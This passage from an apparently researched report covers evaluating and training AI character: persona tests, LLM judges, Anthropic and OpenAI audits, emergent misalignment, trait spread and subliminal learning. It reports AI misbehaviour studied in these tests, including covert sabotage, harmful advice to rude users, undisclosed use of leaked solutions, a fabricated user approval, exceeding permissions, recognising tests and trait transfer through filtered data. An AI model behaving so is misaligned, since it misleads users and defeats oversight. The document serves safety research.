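Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points, several times the standard error, with both of the benevolent personas, although Maiya and colleagues report that only the saboteur persona caused notable benchmark losses. One of the benevolent personas is the protective one, whose constitution calls for telling hard truths. Qwen's score on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose by more than 10 points with the same two personas.

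The saboteur's lower scores may come from the trait itself. Under its constitution, it is meant to give plausible advice that misleads people, and many of its training examples were subtly wrong answers to factual questions. Qwen's results support this reading, since its TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points while its MMLU score hardly changed. It seems to have kept its knowledge and begun to favor misleading answers. The benchmark questions included no instruction to sabotage, so these results are better evidence of a lasting trait than a choice from a list of options. Llama's results are harder to interpret because its MMLU score fell by 13.5 points, which could reflect either sabotage or real damage to the model's abilities.

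### Telling the model to drop the act

To test whether a persona was more than role-play, Maiya and colleagues added one of eight instructions to each of the 500 prompts. One instruction was to ignore any role-play and answer in a way "that feels true to your real identity." They then ran the persona classifier from the "Tell me more" test on the responses. If a model went back to sounding like a standard assistant, the classifier would usually predict the wrong persona.

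Personas created with system prompts often disappeared. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models had the highest average scores.

The comparison with system prompts is not quite fair. A model that was told to be sarcastic is right to stop when told to stop role-playing, but the trained model's prompt mentions no role for it to stop playing. The result does show that training changed how the model writes by default.

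However, passing the test shows little about the quality of the character. Steering can pass even when its output is barely readable, because it keeps altering the activations whatever the user writes. A model that had only learned to add a sarcastic remark to everything would also pass. A good assistant should keep its values while being able to change its manner, so another test could be to ask the sarcastic assistant for a plain condolence letter, where staying in character would be a failure.

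### When the same model writes and judges

GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred answers for training, inferred which traits the trained models had chosen, and judged their coherence. If GLM associates caring with reassurance in every paragraph, it will write answers like that, the trained models will imitate them, and GLM will classify the results as caring. People might find the same answers cloying, but the tests included no human raters.

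Comparing scores from before and after training removes some of this bias, since GLM judged both versions. It doesn't remove the part that grows as a model learns to write like GLM.

The classifier in the role-play test has a different weakness. It learned to recognize the personas from the tested models' answers to the same 500 prompts without the added instructions. It could therefore identify the nonchalant model by a frequent phrase such as "Just roll with it!" and score the answer as in character even when the advice was no longer relaxed. Habits shared by all the personas would not help the classifier tell them apart.

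The researchers also revised the constitutions after testing early versions of the models, and they recommend using the Elo scores to guide the wording. This is a sensible way to develop a character, but a test that has guided development is less useful for evaluating the finished model.

Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce "bias and circularity", and they recommend human raters and replication with other judges. Human raters would probably help more, since Contreras's LLM judges seemed to share the rated models' idea of a good assistant. Adding model judges, or pooling many models' verdicts as the benchmark EigenBench does, can remove one model's peculiarities but not a preference that all the models share. Testing a model in new situations helps with a different problem, which is that it could otherwise pass by repeating what it learned from similar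 prompts.

### Letting a model play the user

People can write only so many test conversations, and a fixed script can't respond to what the assistant says. In an automated audit, one model plays the user in a conversation with the model being tested, and a third model judges the transcript. Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this. Bloom starts from a description of one behavior and writes scenarios that might bring it out. Petri uses scenarios supplied by a researcher and scores each conversation for many behaviors. Anthropic used Petri to compare Claude Mythos Preview with other developers' models.

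*Story Imprinting* used Bloom to test whether GPT-4.1 had learned from stories to harm rude users. Bloom created twelve situations in which someone needs advice, in areas from medicine to cooking, none of which had appeared in the stories. The model playing the user either stayed polite or insulted the assistant midway. Each model was tested in 720 polite conversations and 720 rude ones, 60 of each per situation. In this test, GPT-4.1 gave rude users harmful advice 16% of the time after training on the stories, compared with 0.3% before. The rate was higher when a third of the stories showed sabotage.

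Acting is an unlikely explanation. The conversations contained no requests for harmful advice, and the training had consisted of writing stories on request, which is very different from advising a user over several turns. But running 60 conversations about one situation still tests only that situation, so the experiment is better evidence of how reliably the trait appeared in these twelve situations than of how widely it would appear in others.

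The same test on another model, Kimi-K2.6, showed why someone has to read the transcripts. Kimi gave rude users harmful advice fairly often, even without sabotage training. When the researchers read some of these conversations, they found that Kimi had treated the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and reversed that advice. The judge had correctly identified the advice as harmful, but the cause looked more like sycophancy than malice.

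### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a much larger audit. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions, most written by people. It could invent users, write system prompts, provide software tools, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A judge scored every session on several dozen qualities.

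Ten of these concern character. They cover whether the model is good for the user, supports the user's autonomy, behaves admirably, and shows warmth, humor, intellectual depth and creative skill, and whether it is condescending, moralizes, or loses its character in very long conversations. Mythos 5.1 often did better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but was less warm, less fun and more prone to moralizing. Claude Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on being good for the user, supporting autonomy and behaving admirably.

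Mythos 5.1 showed that last problem but was also less sycophantic than earlier models. Anthropic found the same combination in Claude Sonnet 5, which was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more discouraging or moralizing. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed the drawback in both models.

The scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measurements. The judge scores every session on nearly every quality, so it rates even a conversation about personal finance for sexual content. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on an earlier system card, gives Claude Mythos Preview an average of about 1.4 for misaligned behavior on a scale from 1 to 10. That average could come from small problems in many sessions, or from a 9 in one session out of 20 and a perfect 1 in the rest, which would be far more worrying.

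The audit has a version of the GLM problem, because Mythos 5 served as both investigator and judge, with help from a variant trained without safeguards, and Anthropic trains all its Claude models toward the same constitution. Anthropic checks for one form of favoritism by having a model grade the same bad transcript twice, once told that Claude wrote it and once told that another developer's model did. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient toward Claude. This suggests that the named author has little effect on its grades, but a judge could still favor Claude's idea of warmth without knowing who wrote a transcript.

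Coverage is also uneven. Anthropic lists very long interactions as a potential blind spot of the audit, and the score for losing character depends on those interactions. Most sessions are in English.

Another test is meant to distinguish Claude's intended character from general good behavior. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, from the same set of notes, the investigator studies 40 areas in which the constitution calls for something different from what a well-behaved model would do anyway. It then creates situations where the model has to choose between the two, and the judge scores the result from −3 to +3. The design is good because most competent assistants would pass a test of politeness, whatever their constitution. Anthropic later reported that Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution.

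*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the model that replaced Fable 5.1 in November. The card again includes an automated behavioral audit.

### Signs that the model knows

A model that was only acting out its character could pass even an unfamiliar test if it realized it was being tested. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a user grew heavily dependent on Mythos 5.1 over many months of conversations. The model handled this well, declining to make the user's major decisions and repeatedly suggesting that the user turn to friends, family and a therapist. The researchers also examined the activations of an early version of the model with a tool that translates them into short descriptions. Several descriptions presented the conversation as an exercise for a grader, although nobody had mentioned grading.

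This finding weakens the simulation as evidence of how the model would treat a real user, but it doesn't show that the kindness was an act. The descriptions are themselves a model's output and could be wrong. A model could also recognize a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. In some cases from the same analysis, the model seemed to know that it was being tested on refusing and complied anyway.

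Tests in which the trait is less obviously the subject avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic gave models coding tasks with the solution accidentally left in the files, for example in a newer copy of the same software. The models could use the solution without breaking any barrier, and the test checked whether they would tell the user. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without disclosing it 70.1% of the time, although the broader audit had found it somewhat more honest than its predecessors. Like the clerk that endorsed a charter and then hired the cheapest crew, the model did worse when it had to apply the trait in its work.

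Such results can be hard to interpret. For example, another honesty test establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say the opposite. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models, mainly because it followed system prompts that called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning showed that it knew the claims were false and considered them fairly harmless. A score that counts only contradictions treats such claims the same whether the user asked for a conspiracy theorist in a play, which would be compatible with honesty, or didn't know about the system prompt, which would make the claims deceptive.

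### OpenAI's tests and real use

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also reports tests that bear on character, including whether the model adds needlessly judgmental caveats and whether it encourages emotional reliance in teenagers. GPT-6 Astra did better on both than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 real tasks from OpenAI's own coding work, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior.

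OpenAI built another test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether the model goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. As a rule of thumb, no failures in 100 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if real situations are just like the test. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its private reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less dependable way to catch a model that only pretends to behave well.

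Records of real use can show whether a test's findings hold outside it. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to get around a requirement for human approval. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use, it found the same behavior in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In one, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. The published monitoring results concern misconduct, so they can't be used to check the audit's scores for warmth or humor.

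## Traits that change without being targeted

A test of candor can show that training made an assistant more candid, but not what else the training changed. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to reply frankly to people who share weak poems. The assistant may also become frank about business plans. This is spread, where the trained trait appears on subjects the data did not cover. The assistant may also become colder. This is coupling, where a different trait changes along with the trained one. Leakage occurs if the developer wanted frankness only in an optional "tough critic" mode, but users who never chose that mode get it anyway.

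Character training relies on traits spreading beyond the subjects in the examples, since nobody can write examples for every subject. Flaws in the examples can spread too, including to subjects where nobody thought to look for them. Coupling, where training one trait also changes another, is welcome when the developer would have chosen the second trait anyway, as when an assistant trained to be candid about other people's mistakes also becomes candid about its own, but unwelcome in cases like Dhoot and colleagues' risk-averse models, which also came to prefer smaller, earlier rewards. Leakage, where a trait appears without the prompt used in training, is a fault if the trait was meant to be an optional mode, but it is what a developer wants when training under a generic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant".

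### From insecure code to general malice

These changes became a prominent concern after a February 2025 finding, which *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful advice and assert that AIs should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, and in 6% on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the eight questions.

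Training on the same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the data explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the intent an answer implies. On this view, the trained trait was malice toward the user, and it spread to new subjects. Someone who described the trained trait as "writes insecure code" would instead call the result coupling. Whether a change counts as spread or coupling depends on which trait the examples show, and the developer may have misjudged that.

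Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations: training strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already had, the data implies bad intent, or the training process favors broad changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the persona explanation with an experiment on a small group of activation directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. The intent explanation could also be right, since bad intent in the data may be what strengthens the persona.

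### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a consistent relationship between how strongly a model learns a trait and how far the trait spreads. They trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on those subjects and on others, such as cooking and home repair. In one training example, a beginner asks which skateboarding tricks to try, and the answer recommends stair sets, "the bigger the better", without protective gear. They also trained models to be sycophantic about law or medicine and tested them on subjects such as finance.

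By varying the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, the researchers got models that had learned each trait to different degrees. They then applied a probit transform to the rates, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. After this transform, the rates inside and outside the training subject fell close to a straight line:

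$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers that show the trait on the training subject, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share on another subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. In an invented example, the intercept $\alpha$ is −0.5, the slope $\beta$ is 0.6, and the model gives unsafe advice 84% of the time on the training subject. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.84) \approx 1$, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.1, which corresponds to about 54% on the other subject. If the rate on the training subject is 50%, the right-hand side is −0.5, which corresponds to about 31%.

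Each pair of subjects has its own line, which was mostly the same across the five models, even though they came from four families. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. A developer could use predictions this accurate as a warning that a trait will spread, but not to rule that out.

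In the largest model, a Qwen with 14 billion parameters, two common ways of restraining training did little to confine the trait to its subject. Training only a small set of added weights and penalizing large weights each changed the slope by no more than 0.13. Weaker training reduced the spread, but only because the model learned less of the trait.

Changing which layers were trained made more difference. Updating only the last three layers gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than updating only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repair, for example, the slope was 0.37 instead of 0.63. The benefit depends on how well the model has learned the trait. If the slope in the invented case falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the outside rate drops from 54% to 42% when the inside rate is 84%, but stays at 31% when the inside rate is 50%. The pattern was similar in the experiments.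 Among models with nearly equal inside rates, training the last layers rather than the first lowered the outside rate by a median of only 2 points. Where both inside rates were at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

Sycophancy spread almost completely, whichever layers the researchers trained. A model that flattered users about law flattered them about as often on other subjects. This may be partly because agreeing with someone requires no knowledge of the subject. The questions may also have been too similar. In both sycophancy examples printed in the paper, a man gives his name and states a false belief. If the test questions have the same form, only their topic was new to the model.

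All five models were small, and both traits were undesirable and fairly easy to recognize. It is unclear whether the linear relation holds for a subtle good trait such as candor. A candid assistant has to notice that a business plan is weak before it can say so, and learning to criticize poems may not help with that. The rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. On the same set of answers, the judge classified 25.4% as unsafe under the paper's main instructions and 4.3% as misaligned under stricter ones from Betley and colleagues' work. The relation was roughly linear under both.

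### Warmth and flattery

The clearest evidence that training one trait can change others comes from a study of warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to be warmer, instructing it to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with verifiable answers about medicine, general knowledge and popular falsehoods.

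On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

All the models but the smallest scored about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the errors were not simply due to a general loss of ability. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These did about as well as the original models or better, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the errors either. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also raised error rates, though less consistently than training did.

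One possible reason is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model learns the two habits together from human text. Another is that the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, and a reply that validates a user's feelings can easily end up validating their opinion too. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so some flattery may have entered the training data unnoticed.

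Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm disagreement, such as the way a skilled therapist might challenge a client. For the weak poem, such a reply would be kind about the effort and clear about the forced rhymes. They did not test this, and it may not fully separate the traits, because traits also change together without any new training data. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) reports that steering a model's activations toward one Big Five trait changed others too, even after the researchers removed the geometric overlap between the directions for different traits.

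### Eleven characters, eleven constitutions

Ibrahim and colleagues knew which side effect to look for. A broader search needs a way to score any model on any trait, and *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. Two models answer the same scenario, and a third judges which answer better fits a constitution. The models that answer do not see the constitution, and the judge does not know which models wrote the answers. If the judge's preference reverses when the order of the answers is swapped, the comparison counts as a tie.

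From many such verdicts, the method estimates $T_{ij}$, the degree to which judge $i$ favors the answers of model $j$. Each model's score $t_j$ is then a weighted average of what all the judges think of it, and the weights are the judges' own scores:

$$t_j=\sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

Suppose there are only two models, A and B. Judge A gives 0.7 of its trust to A's answers and 0.3 to B's, and judge B gives 0.6 to A's and 0.4 to B's. The scores that satisfy the equation and add up to 1 are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so A's verdicts count twice as much as B's. The method assumes that a model that fits the constitution better is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues consider this likely for kindness but less likely for plain speaking, and it is doubtful for a constitution that describes a saboteur.

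*Side Effects of Character Training*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies EigenBench to the eleven personas that Maiya and colleagues trained into Qwen 2.5 7B. It scores every trained model against every persona's constitution, using moral dilemmas that an AI might face. The main comparison uses the models from the end of the preference stage. These models gained an average of 156 points over the original Qwen on their own constitutions, which corresponds to a score $t_j$ about 2.5 times the original's. The sycophantic model gained the most (241 points) and the protective one the least (15).

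Training for any of the other ten personas, even the caring one, lowered the model's score on the protective persona's constitution, which calls for honesty and concern for humanity. The paper suggests that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be good in this sense, so almost any further training would make it less so. The procedure could also be responsible, since all the personas learned from GLM's answers. The test may matter too, because a poetic or humorous reply to a serious dilemma can seem less honest or caring than a plain one.

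The sarcastic model scored higher on the saboteur's constitution than the saboteur did, gaining 140 points over the original model compared with the saboteur's 115. However, the printed examples suggest that some judges took irony literally. In one dilemma, an AI that runs a city's traffic system can hide its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic model mocked the idea, saying that such an AI would be "an autonomous traffic dictator", and the judge took this as support for concealment. In another case, the model recommended a proper fail-safe and the judge still found it misaligned. Sarcasm may therefore be less closely linked to sabotage than the scores suggest, but it is still a problem if a user asks a serious question and can't tell what the assistant recommends.

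### What a prompt changes

The same study put the constitutions into the original Qwen's system prompt instead of training on them. Prompts worked well for humor, sarcasm, nonchalance and poetry, but for the mathematical persona, the prompted model scored 26 points below the original, while the trained one scored 223 above it. The study describes the side effects of prompting as somewhat stronger overall than those of training, though the two most worrying ones were weaker or absent. Prompted sarcasm did not score high on sabotage, apparently because judges recognized it as a joke. Several prompts raised the score on the protective constitution, including the saboteur prompt, because Qwen tended to refuse the saboteur role and argue for honesty.

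In a further experiment, the researchers trained caring, sarcastic and saboteur models and ran each with a prompt for each persona, making nine versions. Leaving aside effects specific to particular combinations, training accounted for 95% of the variation in how caring the versions seemed, but only 43% of the variation in how much they seemed like saboteurs. A caring prompt undid most of the sabotage and sarcasm, while the caring model changed little under any of the prompts. A prompt can therefore hold back some side effects, as long as it stays in place.

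### Traits trained under one prompt

A developer who wants a playful mode might train playfulness under a system prompt that asks for it. OpenAI did something similar with a nerdy personality for ChatGPT, and that personality's creature metaphors also appeared under other personalities. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when behavior trained under one system prompt appears under others. They took two small models, four behaviors (including sycophancy and mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts, and trained a separate version for each combination. They then tested each of the 120 versions under the other prompts.

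When the goblin behavior was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", it also appeared under many other prompts. When it was trained under some less ordinary prompts, it mostly stayed confined to them. Prompts that caused a larger change in the model's activations before training, compared with no system prompt, tended to confine the behavior better, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues propose that training under a prompt close to the default changes a persona common to all contexts, while training under a distant prompt changes something more local.

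To test this, they first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. They then trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt. Its rate of sycophancy under that prompt differed from its average rate under other prompts by only 5.6 points, compared with 26 points without the first step. A developer who wants a self-contained mode should therefore make its prompt clearly different from the default before training begins.

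Zhao and colleagues also tried penalizing the model during training for departing from a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, the penalty lowered the rate of cheating on tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues penalized any large weight, whatever it does, which may be why their penalties had so little effect on the spread of a trait.

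A trait can also seem to have disappeared when it has only become harder to trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the data, training on good conversations afterwards, and using a training prompt that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model associates the behavior with that prompt. After any of these, a model could look well behaved in standard tests and still be broadly misaligned in certain contexts. Tests should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data. For example, some of Betley and colleagues' models seemed unaffected by training on insecure code, but gave misaligned answers when asked to write their replies as Python strings.

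## Hidden transfer of traits from the generating model

The side effects in the previous section came from features a reader could find in the training examples, such as a security flaw or a warm tone. A trained model can also acquire traits of the model that wrote its examples. Suppose a developer wants a playful assistant and picks a generating model that, unknown to the developer, tends to flatter people. The flattery could spread through content if some of the playful answers praise a user's weak poem. Other habits could spread through style, meaning recognizable wording and formatting. For example, Llama may have picked up GLM's preference for prose over numbered lists this way. The trained model could also become more flattering even though the answers contain no flattery or anything a reader would connect with it. This hidden transfer is called subliminal learning.

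### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it write only sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that broke a strict format, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest without the system prompt, and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 named the generating model's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time after this training, compared with 12% after training on numbers from a model with no favorite. The effect also appeared when the generating model wrote code or step-by-step reasoning about math problems.

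Misalignment transferred as well as harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned model write numbers, then removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. In another version of the experiment, the training data was reasoning from a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked aligned, but the model trained on it still became misaligned. Models trained on reasoning from aligned models did not.

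To check whether the filters had missed something, Cloud and colleagues asked LLM judges to detect the traits, put examples in a model's prompt to see if it could work out the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have since had some success by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

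Whether a model names the owl as its favorite animal shows little about whether it has acquired a character. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* argues that, because the generating model in these studies always likes the animal, the tests cannot distinguish a model that has come to like owls from one that is just more likely to mention them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, mention that a model trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving model never names the cat as its *least* favorite animal, which suggests a real preference.

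Results for more complex traits are mixed. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the belief that AI is superior to humans did not transfer from a prompted model, and even simple preferences clearly transferred in only one of four models. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) replicated an experiment in which a model that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. Models trained on those answers became better at counting letters, although the data included no counting questions.

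### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about how such transfer is possible. Two models start with the same weights. The generating model acquires a trait, which changes its weights slightly, by $\Delta_T$. The other model then takes one small training step toward matching the generating model's outputs on some input, and this changes its weights by $\Delta_S$. In the simplest case, where training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs,

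$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\;\approx\;\eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge\;0.$$

Here $\eta$ is a positive constant set by the size of the step, and $J$ describes how strongly each output on that input depends on each weight, so $J\,\Delta_T$ is the difference the trait makes to those outputs. A square cannot be negative, so the step never leads away from the generating model, whatever the input. If the trait makes no difference to the outputs on an input, the expression is zero and the model learns nothing about the trait from it.

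A made-up model with weights $a$ and $b$ and output $3a+b$ shows how this works. Acquiring the trait raises $a$ by 0.1 and lowers $b$ by 0.1, so the output rises by 0.2. Training the other model to match this output increases both of its weights, $a$ three times as much as $b$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, $a$ rises by 0.06 and $b$ by 0.02. Although $b$ has moved in the wrong direction, the distance between the two models has shrunk from 0.141 to 0.126.

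The theorem requires identical starting weights, a generating model that has not moved far from them, and a single small step, whereas actual training takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement that does not guarantee later steps will keep pointing toward the generating model, especially if that model has moved a long way. In the case of the owls, the generating model was given a system prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, so $\Delta_T$ is zero and the theorem does not directly apply. This matters for character training, where the generating model is usually prompted.

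Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this transfer over many training steps. They used a small network that Cloud and colleagues had also studied, which has ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained one copy to recognize digits, then trained a second copy with the same starting weights to match only the first copy's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without seeing any digits in training, the second copy recognized 55% of them on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

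At each step, the researchers compared the direction of training with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive at 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed this overlap throughout training, accuracy fell to 10%, while the second copy matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. A very weak pull toward a trait can therefore be enough to transfer it if the pull continues throughout training.

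### Accidental connections inside a model

Blank and colleagues propose that a language model's system prompt acts much like a single direction added to the model's activations, and that a model trained on the output learns a similar direction. When they removed the prompt's direction from the generating model as it wrote the numbers, almost no preference transferred. Undoing the trained model's change along the learned direction removed more than half of the preference.

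This could also explain why some preferences do not transfer. For four of the 16 animals, including frogs and rabbits, the researchers could not make Qwen 2.5 7B prefer the animal even by adding its direction by hand, and none of these four preferences transferred. But Feng and colleagues later got preferences for frogs and rabbits to transfer strongly in the same model by training a very small adapter at a carefully chosen learning rate. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the training settings and not the trait.

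A love of cats could affect which numbers a model writes through a meaningful link, such as writing more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. The link could also be an accident of the model's weights, with no meaning outside that model. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy version as both the generating model and the trained model. Noise should drown out meaningful links but create more accidental ones. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which supports the accidental explanation.

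If they are right, the starting weights have to match because only a model with the same accidental links can connect the numbers to cats. Their explanation would also account for why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. However, the noise may have made the models easier to influence in general. The researchers did not give the two models different noise, which would have shown whether the noise has to be shared. They note that they ran only one version of the experiment and that it does not prove noise drives the effect in ordinary models.

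Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the trained model learns. In their Gemma and Llama models, training on numbers generated by a prompted model did not produce a single direction of the kind Blank and colleagues describe. The two groups mostly used different models, so both could be right about the models they tested.

### The same data with different training

Feng and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences from a model that loved cats, Qwen named the cat 3% of the time when training updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when it updated only the smallest possible adapter. Penalizing large weight changes also made the transfer stronger.

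These common ways to limit what fine-tuning does to a model strengthened the transfer. The researchers suggest that a favorite animal is a simple change, which a model with little freedom to adjust learns, while one with more freedom can memorize individual sequences instead. More data also strengthened the transfer. With 500,000 different sequences, even the model that could change all its weights acquired a strong preference. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect.

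These results correct two earlier conclusions, that subliminal learning happens only with adapters and that it needs a particular kind of optimizer. They also mean that a developer who sees no transfer in a trial run could still see it in the final run if that run uses more data or a smaller adapter.

### When the two models are unrelated

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen 2.5 or other GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. Transfer therefore depends on a shared starting point rather than a shared company or name.

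Traits can also transfer weakly between different model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same million sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama model named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

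Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families much more easily. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had Gemma 3 12B answer everyday requests briefly while expressing a love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed any answer that mentioned the subject, directly or indirectly, then had an LLM judge check each answer three times. Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models trained on the remaining answers all began naming the subject as their favorite. The Qwen model was about as susceptible as the Gemma model that had written the answers.

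That last detail suggests that the content of the answers caused the transfer. If accidental links inside Gemma were responsible, it should have been far more susceptible. Some of the surviving answers contain hints. Asked for a metaphor for how homework can make a student feel, the Catholic Gemma wrote "A thorny crown", and the British one compared winter to "A grey, tweed cloak". Models also sometimes picked up a preference for a related subject. For example, those trained on the Stalin data preferred Lenin.

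One commenter on the post argued for reserving the name "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models, and calling this effect "subtle generalization". Feng and colleagues provide evidence for that distinction. About one in 200 of the published Catholicism answers contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", and a newer judge rejected about half of those. When they generated the data again and filtered it with this judge, the trained models named Catholicism about half as often. The remaining effect could come from fainter hints or from something else.

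Traits closer to character also pass between unrelated models. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) had one model answer 20,000 general prompts and trained an unrelated model on the answers. The table includes Feng and colleagues' results for comparison.

| Trait | Generating model | Trained model | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cats (numbers only) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | A few percent |
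| Blackmails in Anthropic's test | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super | 5% | 26% |
| Blackmails in Anthropic's test | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Not reported | 0–1% |
| Denies documented facts about China | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 35% |

The result about China is the most surprising, because an LLM judge found only four answers on sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000, and the 35% rate was measured after removing them. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible. Conmy also found that a Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers expressed more distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, though far less than Gemma did. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google made no difference, which is evidence against the explanation that the Qwen model had learned to identify as Gemma and behaved accordingly.

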